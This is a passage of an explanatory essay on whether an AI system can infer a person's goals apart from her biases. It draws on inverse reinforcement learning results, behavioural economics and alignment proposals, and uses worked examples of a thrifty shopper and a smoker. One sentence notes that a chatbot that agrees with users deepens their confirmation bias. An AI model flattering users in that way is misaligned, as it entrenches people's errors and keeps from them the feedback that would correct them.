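The first two columns are averages calculated from the results in the paper's appendix. Both learned planners beat both fixed assumptions overall. But Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the bias is much smaller than the loss from using an inaccurate network. For the optimal person, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the known-reward method and 86.2% for the near-optimal one. (The appendix gives 88.5% for the near-optimal method, and 86.2% for a variant that trained the planner and the rewards in turn.)

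That conclusion holds for everyone without noise, including people with biases. The exact planner did better on average than the networks, even though it had the wrong model of most of these people. With noise, the networks did far better. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the exact planner also assumed the wrong amount of noise. Shah and colleagues didn't test an exact planner that allowed for more noise, which might have beaten the networks both with and without noise.

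The table also suggests that much of what the networks learned was how noisy each person was. Without noise, learning the planner did no better than assuming optimal choice. The noisy discounters provide the clearest evidence that a network learned a real bias. The known-reward method recovered almost 99% of the reward for both types of noisy discounter, compared with about 76% for the network that assumed noisy rationality.

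The network trained from scratch was given no known rewards and started with no assumption of competence. It predicted people's moves in new mazes better than any other method. For the optimal person, it predicted 72.4% of moves correctly, compared with 63.6% for the network that started near optimal. But the reward it inferred was useless, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect. That reward scored 2.6%, with a margin of error larger than the score.

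### The two assumptions and the thrifty woman

Known rewards could help with the ticked boxes. Suppose we ask her to make 20 practice purchases, each with an expensive box already ticked, and tell her to spend as little as possible. If she keeps all 20 defaults, the cause must lie in her planner, because we know what she wants. With the same unknown probability of keeping a default as before, accounting for the 20 kept boxes in her real purchases now adds only about 1 bit to the thrift explanation. The rival explanation still needs 20 bits for its rule, so the thrift explanation is favoured by 19 bits. The practice purchases provide the evidence that she tends to keep defaults, so we don't have to assume that bias in advance.

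But practice purchases have the same weakness as calibrating her noise level, since she may behave differently at home. If she unticks all 20 boxes in practice, the program learns that her planner handles defaults well. If she then keeps all 20 defaults at home, that counts about 38 bits against the thrift hypothesis and the rival wins by 18 bits, so the practice purchases would have made the inference worse. We also have to assume that saving money is her only goal during practice.

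Assuming that the woman is close to optimal rules out the explanation that she wants to waste money and fails. But it also favours the wrong explanation, that she wants to keep defaults, over the right one, that she keeps them by mistake. An optimal planner with a utility function that values keeping defaults already predicts all 100 choices, so training has nothing to correct. A utility function that values thrift fits those choices only if the planner moves away from optimal.

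The mazes gave the learned planners some protection that her purchases don't, because each maze had its own reward function while the planner stayed the same. If the woman keeps defaults when she is trying to save money, when she is trying to save time and when she is choosing a pension for her children, one rule in the planner covers all three cases. Putting the rule into her goals means writing it into each goal separately, using 20 bits each time. The description is therefore shorter with the rule in the planner, but only because the method doesn't allow the goals to share a part. If we let her have one lasting wish to keep defaults alongside her other goals, the rule again takes the same number of bits in either place.

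Shah and colleagues also let the reward depend only on which square a person occupied, not on her actions. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, we can sometimes recover such a reward up to a constant if we know the planner and how the world works. For the thrifty woman, allowing only rewards that depend on her bank balance would exclude the rival, but it would also exclude rewards for anything else she might reasonably want.

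### Recent attempts to infer both

Newer methods mostly look for extra structure in how the errors arise. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates the biases themselves by modelling how attention shapes a person's plans. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses attention to recover the reward. Standard methods treat all demonstrations as equally informative, but the person demonstrating a task may overlook some of its features. The robot therefore directs the person's attention to those features and collects more demonstrations. The model uses the same reward function for all the demonstrations, but gives each feature different levels of rationality in the earlier and later ones.

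We could point out the ticked boxes to the thrifty woman and ask her to shop again. If she unticks them, the model gives these later choices more weight, and they favour thrift. The method needs them because a low level of rationality treats the choice about an overlooked feature as a coin toss, whereas someone who overlooks a ticked box always leaves it ticked. Under thrift, 20 kept boxes would then take 20 bits to describe, exactly as many as the rival needs for its rule, and any further ones would put the rival ahead. The model also assumes that directing her attention doesn't change her goals. Its levels of rationality were tuned with simulated people, so they may not suit a real shopper.

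*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) compares many people instead. It assumes that the reward behind each person's judgements depends on both unbiased and spurious features. It proves that a model can isolate the unbiased features if everyone responds to all of them, no spurious feature affects everyone, and several technical conditions hold. This would work if some shoppers kept defaults and others ignored them, but not for a bias that everybody has. Under the same conditions, anything that only some people care about counts as spurious, even if they really want it.

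*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) addresses the prior question of whether behaviour can identify a person's bias at all. It focuses mainly on confirmation bias, in which people learn more from feedback that supports what they already believe. A chatbot that agrees with them makes this worse, because they never get the feedback that would correct them. In this setting, further conversation can strengthen the error, whereas earlier work on imperfect demonstrators often assumes that errors fade with experience.

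Intervening can reveal more than watching, but how much more depends on which explanations we want to separate. Suppose an assistant clears one of the thrifty woman's pre-ticked boxes before she sees the form. If she believes the expensive option is safer, we would expect her to tick the box herself. If she leaves it blank, she may be keeping the new default out of habit, or because keeping defaults is what she wants.

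## Evidence from reflection, framing and the structure of thought

Watching the thrifty woman make more purchases won't show whether she keeps defaults out of habit or because she wants to. But we could tell her about the habit and see whether she stops, ask other people whether it looks like a mistake, or find out how she reaches her decisions. We can judge each kind of evidence by whether it supports the hypothesis that she values only thrift over the hypothesis that she also values keeping defaults, and by whether it helps with the smoker.

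### Telling her about the habit

Kosoy argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that people change their behaviour when they learn that it is irrational. This suggests a test. We tell the woman that she left 20 boxes ticked last year and what they cost her. We count the habit as a mistake if she starts unticking the boxes and as a goal if she doesn't.

Suppose she makes another 100 choices after this conversation, 20 of them with ticked boxes, and picks the cheaper option every time. Thrift and the rival now each account for 180 of her 200 choices, since thrift mispredicts the ticked-box choices before the conversation and the rival mispredicts those after it. Their competence scores are equal and thrift is 20 bits shorter, so it now ranks ahead of the rival, which led by 49 bits before the conversation.

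Another candidate scores higher than both. This utility function assigns value to keeping defaults until somebody mentions the habit, and only to money after that. All 200 of her choices are optimal under it, so its competence score is 200 bits, compared with about 109 for thrift. Even if its extra rules take 40 bits to describe, it leads thrift by about 51 bits. Ranking candidates by competence score therefore makes the effect of the conversation part of her inferred goals, as it did with the habit.

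The test works only if we specify that choices made after the conversation are better evidence than those made before it. If we score only the second 100 choices, thrift gets 100 bits and the rival gets 30.7. The function with the extra rules ties with thrift on competence but loses because it is longer. Trusting informed choices is a normative assumption, though many people would probably accept it about themselves.

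The smoker fails the test because she has read the warning on the packet and knows that she breaks her resolutions, but still smokes. We would therefore have to count smoking as one of her goals. Kosoy makes an exception for errors too minor to be worth correcting, but a habit that can cause lung cancer is hardly minor. We could relax the test and require only that she calls smoking a mistake or tries to stop, but then we would need a way to decide which of her statements and attempts are sincere.

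People may also keep behaving the same way because they don't believe us when we tell them they are biased. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research on the *bias blind spot*, people's difficulty in seeing their own biases. A shopper could agree that default options influence other people and still think she chose carefully each time she accepted one.

Persuasion causes the opposite problem. When Slovic and Tversky argued for one answer to the Allais paradox, some participants switched to it. They may have recognised a mistake, or just found the argument convincing. An insurance salesman could change the thrifty woman's choices by telling her that sensible people always buy cover, and her earlier refusals would then count as mistakes under the test. One check is to argue for each side on different occasions. If she changes her behaviour both times, we have mainly learned that she is easy to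 persuade.

We could treat the woman's response as ordinary evidence if we knew how people usually respond. Suppose 80% of people who keep defaults by mistake stop when someone points it out, and 20% of people who like keeping them also stop, because they get talked out of it. If she stops, the odds that she was making a mistake rise by a factor of 4, which is 2 bits of evidence. Any boxes she unticks later add no further evidence, because unticking them follows from the same change of mind.

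For smoking, suppose that after a talk, 30% of those who smoke against their own wishes stop, and so do 5% of those who are happy to smoke. When our smoker carries on, the odds that she wants to smoke rise by a factor of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4. So behaviour that continues after a talk is weak evidence of a goal when the mistake is hard to correct. All four percentages are invented, and we could measure them only if we already knew which people were making a mistake.

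### Mistakes that save effort

Like Kosoy, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace much irrationality to limited computation. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they recommend *resource rationality*, the view that seemingly irrational behaviour is often a rational use of limited time and thought. Habits, for example, can spare people laborious planning when they are in a hurry. They want programs to account for such errors and give more weight to choices people make after longer deliberation. They suggest this may succeed where a simplicity prior fails.

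Limited attention could explain the thrifty woman's behaviour well. If she leaves boxes ticked because reading the forms takes too much attention, an assistant can read them for her and untick the boxes without taking up her attention. An assistant that treats the default as something she values in itself would leave them ticked. We can test the explanation by checking whether she unticks more boxes when more money is at stake or when she has time to spare. If she keeps an expensive default even when she has time, lack of attention probably isn't the reason.

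Armstrong and Mindermann are more doubtful. They accept that we could in theory redescribe many biases as the best use of limited computation in some "ancestral" range of environments, but they think this would be extremely difficult in practice. It would also assume that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's goals, which they say is certainly false. The second objection seems to apply only to explanations that appeal to evolution. A model of how people read forms today doesn't need to appeal to evolution, but it must still assume how much effort attention takes, and if it assumes enough effort, it can make any careless habit look sensible.

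### What people agree is irrational

The no-free-lunch theorem applies to human observers too, yet people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation and that go beyond a preference for simplicity. A program might use these assumptions too.

Armstrong likes to illustrate the agreement with the anchoring experiment, using the example of people whose social security digits affect how much they will pay for chocolates. Almost everyone calls this a bias, and nobody argues that people value paying prices close to numbers they have just heard.

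He then imagines two sellers of the same chocolates, one polite and one very rude. He expects people to pay the rude seller less and to disagree about whether this is a bias, since rudeness doesn't change the chocolate but may be a reasonable thing to care about. Finally, he imagines that one batch is delicious and the other disgusting. People would pay more for the delicious one, and nearly everyone would call that a preference. In all three cases, changing one detail changes the price people pay, so the difference between a bias and a preference has to come from the people judging. The last two cases are predictions, not experimental results, though they seem very plausible.

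Suppose 90 out of 100 people say that keeping a default for unwanted insurance is a mistake, and we treat this as prior odds of 9 to 1. Those odds add 3.2 bits, far too little to overcome the rival's 49-bit lead on the competence score. But they are enough to decide between full planner-reward pairs, because the rule about defaults takes about the same number of bits whether it is in the planner or the reward. Observing more purchases doesn't change the result, because both pairs predict them equally well.

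As noted earlier, judgements of rationality vary with culture and question order, which limits how far we can rely on them. The 1984 study of Americans and Indians, which Armstrong and Mindermann quote, traced the differences to cultural ideas about what a person is, not to differences in information, so telling the judges more about the case might not bring them closer to agreement. Armstrong and Mindermann also reject simply asking a person how rational she is, because her answer could have been different if she had had different experiences or heard the question phrased differently.

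This does little to weaken the verdict on unwanted insurance. It matters more for the smoker, because some people would say she is addicted and others that she enjoys smoking and accepts the risk. If they split 55 to 45, their answers provide only about 0.3 bits of evidence. People agree most in easy cases, but an assistant needs more help with the hard ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare judging irrationality to social skills, which feel simple but are very complicated to write as an algorithm. A program would presumably have to learn from many human verdicts, including mistaken ones. Psychologists discovered many biases only recently, so the people giving those verdicts may overlook others that nobody has described yet.

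### Choices that change with the presentation

Economists can find suspect choices more systematically by checking whether a person's choice changes with the *frame*. A frame is a feature of how someone presents a choice, such as which option is the default, that affects what people choose but not how good the options are for them. If the choice changes, economists can discard it or adjust for the frame's effect.

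*The precision fallacy* (Thoma, 2026) describes a cautious way to infer what is better for a person from her choices, which the economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed in 2009. They set aside choices that result from a clearly identifiable mistake, such as a false belief. In the remaining choices, one option counts as better for her than another if she prefers it in every context. If her preference depends on the context, the framework doesn't rank the two options.

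For example, suppose the thrifty woman ticks an empty box for insurance only if it costs 5 or less, and unticks a pre-ticked one only if it costs more than 50. Insurance is better for her at a price of 3, and going without is better at 60. At 20 her choice depends on the default, so neither option ranks above the other. Leaving them unranked avoids the competence score's error of treating the default as a goal. But it also gives an assistant no reason to untick the box at 20, unless the assistant can show that she overlooked or misunderstood it. Thoma accepts that the framework supports fewer interventions, though she cites work that uses it to make recommendations about pension defaults.

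Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, infer preferences from the people who choose the same option under every frame. They show that plausible assumptions can identify these people's preferences exactly or within some range. To extend the result to everybody, we have to know how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to the frame. Goldin and Reck develop tools for studying this relationship and apply them to data on automatic enrolment in pension plans.

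An example with invented numbers shows why the relationship matters. A company randomly gives its staff one of two pension forms. One leaves them out of the plan unless they join, and the other enrols them unless they leave. Half the staff are lower paid and half are higher paid. We assume nobody deliberately does the opposite of the default.

| | In the plan when the default is out | In the plan when the default is in | Would choose the same on both forms | Share of these who want the plan | Would follow the default |
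|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower paid | 30% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Higher paid | 70% | 90% | 80% | 87.5% | 20% |
| All staff | 50% | 85% | 65% | 77% | 35% |

In the bottom row, 50% of the staff would join even when the default is out, and 15% would leave even when the default is in. These are the consistent choosers, and 50/65 of them, or 77%, want the plan. We know nothing directly about what the other 35%, who follow the default, want. If none of them want the plan, 50% of all staff want it, and if they all do, 85% of all staff want it.

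If the people who follow defaults resembled the consistent choosers, the estimate for the whole company would be 77%. But a larger share of them are lower paid, and lower-paid staff seem less keen on the plan. If we assume instead that they resemble consistent choosers with similar pay, the estimate falls to about 74%. It could fall further if they also differ in some way the company hasn't recorded.

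The thrifty woman follows the default. Suppose companies show her the 20 choices with ticked boxes again, this time with the cheaper option ticked, and she keeps the default every time. Her choice depends on the frame in all 20 cases, so we discard them and score only the 80 choices without a ticked box. Thrift and the rival both get 80 bits of competence, and thrift scores 20 higher overall because it is shorter. This is the result we wanted, and more data no longer makes it worse.

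This result depends entirely on discarding the choices, though. If we keep them and add the 20 new ones, thrift gets 45 bits of competence and the rival gets all 120, so the rival's lead, net of its description length, grows from 49 bits to about 55. The reversal doesn't count against the rival because a woman who values defaults would also keep whichever option was ticked. Classifying the default as a frame assumes that she doesn't value it, so we would reach the same verdict about someone who did.

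The smoker doesn't seem to have a frame that works like this, since she smokes however the shop arranges its shelves. The best candidate is the timing of the decision. In the earlier example, she resolved a week ahead not to smoke but changed her mind on the day. If she could make a binding choice a week ahead, she would refuse the cigarette. If we discard the choices she makes on the day, we infer that she wants to be healthy, and if we discard the earlier ones, we infer that she wants to smoke. If we keep both, Bernheim and Rangel's framework leaves smoking and not smoking unranked.

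### Is there a rational person underneath?

We have been assuming that the frame hides a settled preference. The dominant approach in behavioural welfare economics, *preference purification*, makes a similar assumption. It assigns stable, consistent preferences to an inconsistent person and treats departures from them as mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden objected in 2016 that this presupposes an "inner rational agent" inside a psychological shell that distorts her choices. According to Thoma, they consider such an agent implausible.

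Thoma supports the objection with an example about renting a flat:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

Someone who compares flats by counting their advantages prefers D to C for its size and commute, E to D for its size and surroundings, and C to E for its commute and surroundings. Her preferences are circular. If there were a rational agent inside her, at least one of these choices would be against her own better judgement. But she may have no such judgement, because she has never settled how much extra commuting a larger flat is worth.

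Thoma thinks the best defence of purification is that it describes the preferences a person ought to have, given her underlying desires. Thoma grants, for the sake of argument, that these preferences should be consistent and precise. But we still may not be able to discover them, because there may be several ways to make the person consistent and nothing in her existing attitudes that favours one of them. Thoma calls the mistake of assuming otherwise the precision fallacy.

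The Allais paradox shows how this can happen. In one choice, a person can take €250 million for certain or accept a gamble that pays the same €250 million 89% of the time, €1.25 billion 10% of the time, and otherwise nothing. In the other, she chooses between an 11% chance of €250 million and a 10% chance of €1.25 billion. Many people take the certain €250 million in the first case and the chance of €1.25 billion in the second. This violates expected utility theory, because the first pair of options is the second pair with an 89% chance of €250 million added to both. Someone who chooses this way could become consistent by choosing more cautiously in the second case or more boldly in the first. Thoma suspects that often no psychological fact settles which change would better reflect her attitude to risk.

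An analyst who has to pick one may then rely on their own values. *Merely Means Paternalist* (Thoma, 2023) examines a method in which analysts do this without acknowledging it. They use cumulative prospect theory, a model of risky choice in which losses weigh more than gains and people distort probabilities. They fit the model to someone's choices, remove the extra weight on losses and the probability distortions, and use what remains to calculate what that person should choose.

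Suppose a person values each unit of money equally but counts losses double, and is offered a coin toss that pays 100 or costs 60. She values the toss at 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 2 × 60 = −10 and refuses it. "Debiasing" removes the double weight on losses, which raises the value to 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20, so an adviser would accept the toss for her. But expected utility theory doesn't require her to be neutral about risk in pursuing what she values. She could be consistently cautious and still refuse, so the method imposes an attitude to risk that she may not share. Thoma also doubts that the fitted model isolates how much a person values each outcome.

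The paper on the precision fallacy gives the more everyday example of nudging, whose advocates tend to presume that a shopper who sometimes buys a healthy snack and sometimes an unhealthy one really prefers the healthy one. Thoma doesn't rule out that there may be good reasons to steer people towards health, but she wants economists who do so to admit that they are no longer measuring only what people want, and to make that choice openly and under democratic control.

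The example stipulates that the thrifty woman wants only to save money, so this problem doesn't arise for her. A real customer may never have decided how much money would make reading a form worth the trouble. In that case both thrift and the rival are too precise, and a method that picks either with great confidence attributes to the customer a settled preference that doesn't exist.

### Looking at how someone decides

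These remedies all still rely on what people choose or say. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker player called Alice to show what we could learn from the process behind a choice. She holds two kings, and the cards on the table are another king, two tens, a queen and a seven. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is one of the 990 hands he could have. But he has been betting very confidently. Alice has to call or fold, and she calls.

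She may want to win money. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. In this hand, the reward functions for money and for love are exact opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two algorithms that would make her call:

- In the money algorithm, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half.
- In the love algorithm, she estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half.

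We can't tell from the call which of these she used, but we could by reading the algorithm. In practice we could also watch her play a hand where she knows Bob's cards, although Armstrong and Mindermann point out that our interpretation of what she did would rely on many normative assumptions about people.

Reading the algorithm helps only if its labels mean what they appear to mean. Suppose the quantity labelled "chance of winning" in the love algorithm is actually Bob's chance of winning. Alice then calls when she thinks Bob will probably lose, so she wants the money after all. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this with the problem of *symbol grounding*, or how symbols inside a system come to refer to things outside it. A brain has no written labels, so a researcher who calls a neural signal "value" or "expected loss" has to justify that name with other evidence.

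Even correct labels might not settle the thrifty woman's case. Suppose we discovered that her brain follows the instruction "if a box is ticked, leave it; otherwise, take the cheaper option". We couldn't tell from the instruction alone whether the first half is a flaw in her planner or one of her goals. It would be more informative to find that she works out how much she could save and then fails to act on it, or that she never looks at the price when a box is ticked. Either finding would suggest a mistake, but only if we assume that a person's goals normally play a part in her deliberation.

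Kosoy's superimitation proposal also uses more than visible behaviour. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* models agents as programs, and the AI would identify which program is its user partly by cause and effect. For example, if the two start in the same room, each can quickly affect what the other observes. Once the AI has the user's program, it can tell what she would do in situations that never arise.

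This answers the practical question of where an assistant would get a person's full policy, but not the no-free-lunch theorem, which holds even when the observer knows that policy. Kosoy also notes that the AI would need a way to choose between equivalent programs, and suggests description length. The AI would then favour the shorter of two programs that always led to the same behaviour, even if the longer one better described how the person thinks.

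The proposal could draw more evidence from a person's thoughts. Kosoy is developing a theory of *metacognitive agents*, which can run computations internally and observe the results, as well as act on the world. She speculates that a version of ADAM for such agents would treat some human thoughts as actions and observations. But the proposal is still informal, and she doesn't know how it would work for humans.

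Counting thoughts as actions would give us more evidence about the thrifty woman. Suppose that when each of the 20 bills arrives, she resolves to untick the boxes next time. Thrift now accounts for 100 of 120 actions. The rival also accounts for 100, because it gets the boxes right but the resolutions wrong, so the two tie on competence and thrift wins by 20 bits. But a utility function that values both leaving the boxes ticked and resolving to untick them accounts for all 120. It gains about 75 bits of competence over thrift, so it wins if its extra rules take fewer bits than that. Scoring by competence can therefore count a regular pattern of thought as part of the goal, just as it can any other regular pattern.

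### Values without a utility function

The thrifty woman's resolutions seem to count against the default because they include a reason, namely that she is wasting money. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that reasons like this should come first and that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. A preference shows only that someone ranks one option above another, not why, so it is a poor guide to what they would want in a new situation.

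They propose a model of decisions with three stages. A person first evaluates the options by several standards, such as health, beauty or honesty. She then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, and finally decides. The weighing may leave some options unranked, so that neither is better but they aren't equally good. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They cite experiments in which people do have such incomplete preferences, which a single utility function can't represent exactly.

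This model suggests also asking whether keeping the ticked boxes fulfils any value that the woman recognises. She might give "it saves me money" or "it protects my family" as reasons for other choices. If the only reason to keep a default is that somebody had already ticked the box, the rival utility function contains a term that corresponds to none of her values. For the smoker, pleasure would count as a reason to smoke and health as a reason not to, so we would still need to know how she weighs them.

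People can think of reasons for a choice after they have made it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention psychological theories on which reasons don't typically cause actions, and answer that reasons can still justify actions. That may be enough for an assistant designed to act on what a person would endorse. But a woman who explains the boxes she ticked by saying that it's better to be safe may have found a value that fits her choice even if it played no part in it.

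Kosoy's point that talk of alignment already presupposes values is a good answer to someone who thinks people have no values. It is a weak reply to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who agree that people have values and doubt only that one number can represent them. It also doesn't show that a person's values are complete enough to settle every choice an assistant might face.

Kosoy allows that a human may be several agents, though she thinks they might cooperate well enough to behave like a single one. She develops the simplest model first and complicates it only once it is well understood and clearly inadequate. She also asks critics for a better alternative, or for a concrete problem that can't be solved with expected utility.

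The smoker is a plausible example of this problem, because the part of her that makes resolutions on Monday doesn't cooperate very well with the part that smokes on Sunday. If we model the two parts as one agent, we have to decide which of them is making the mistake before we can say what she wants. An assistant that models them as two agents needs a rule for how much each one counts, and it can't get that rule from her behaviour or her brain.
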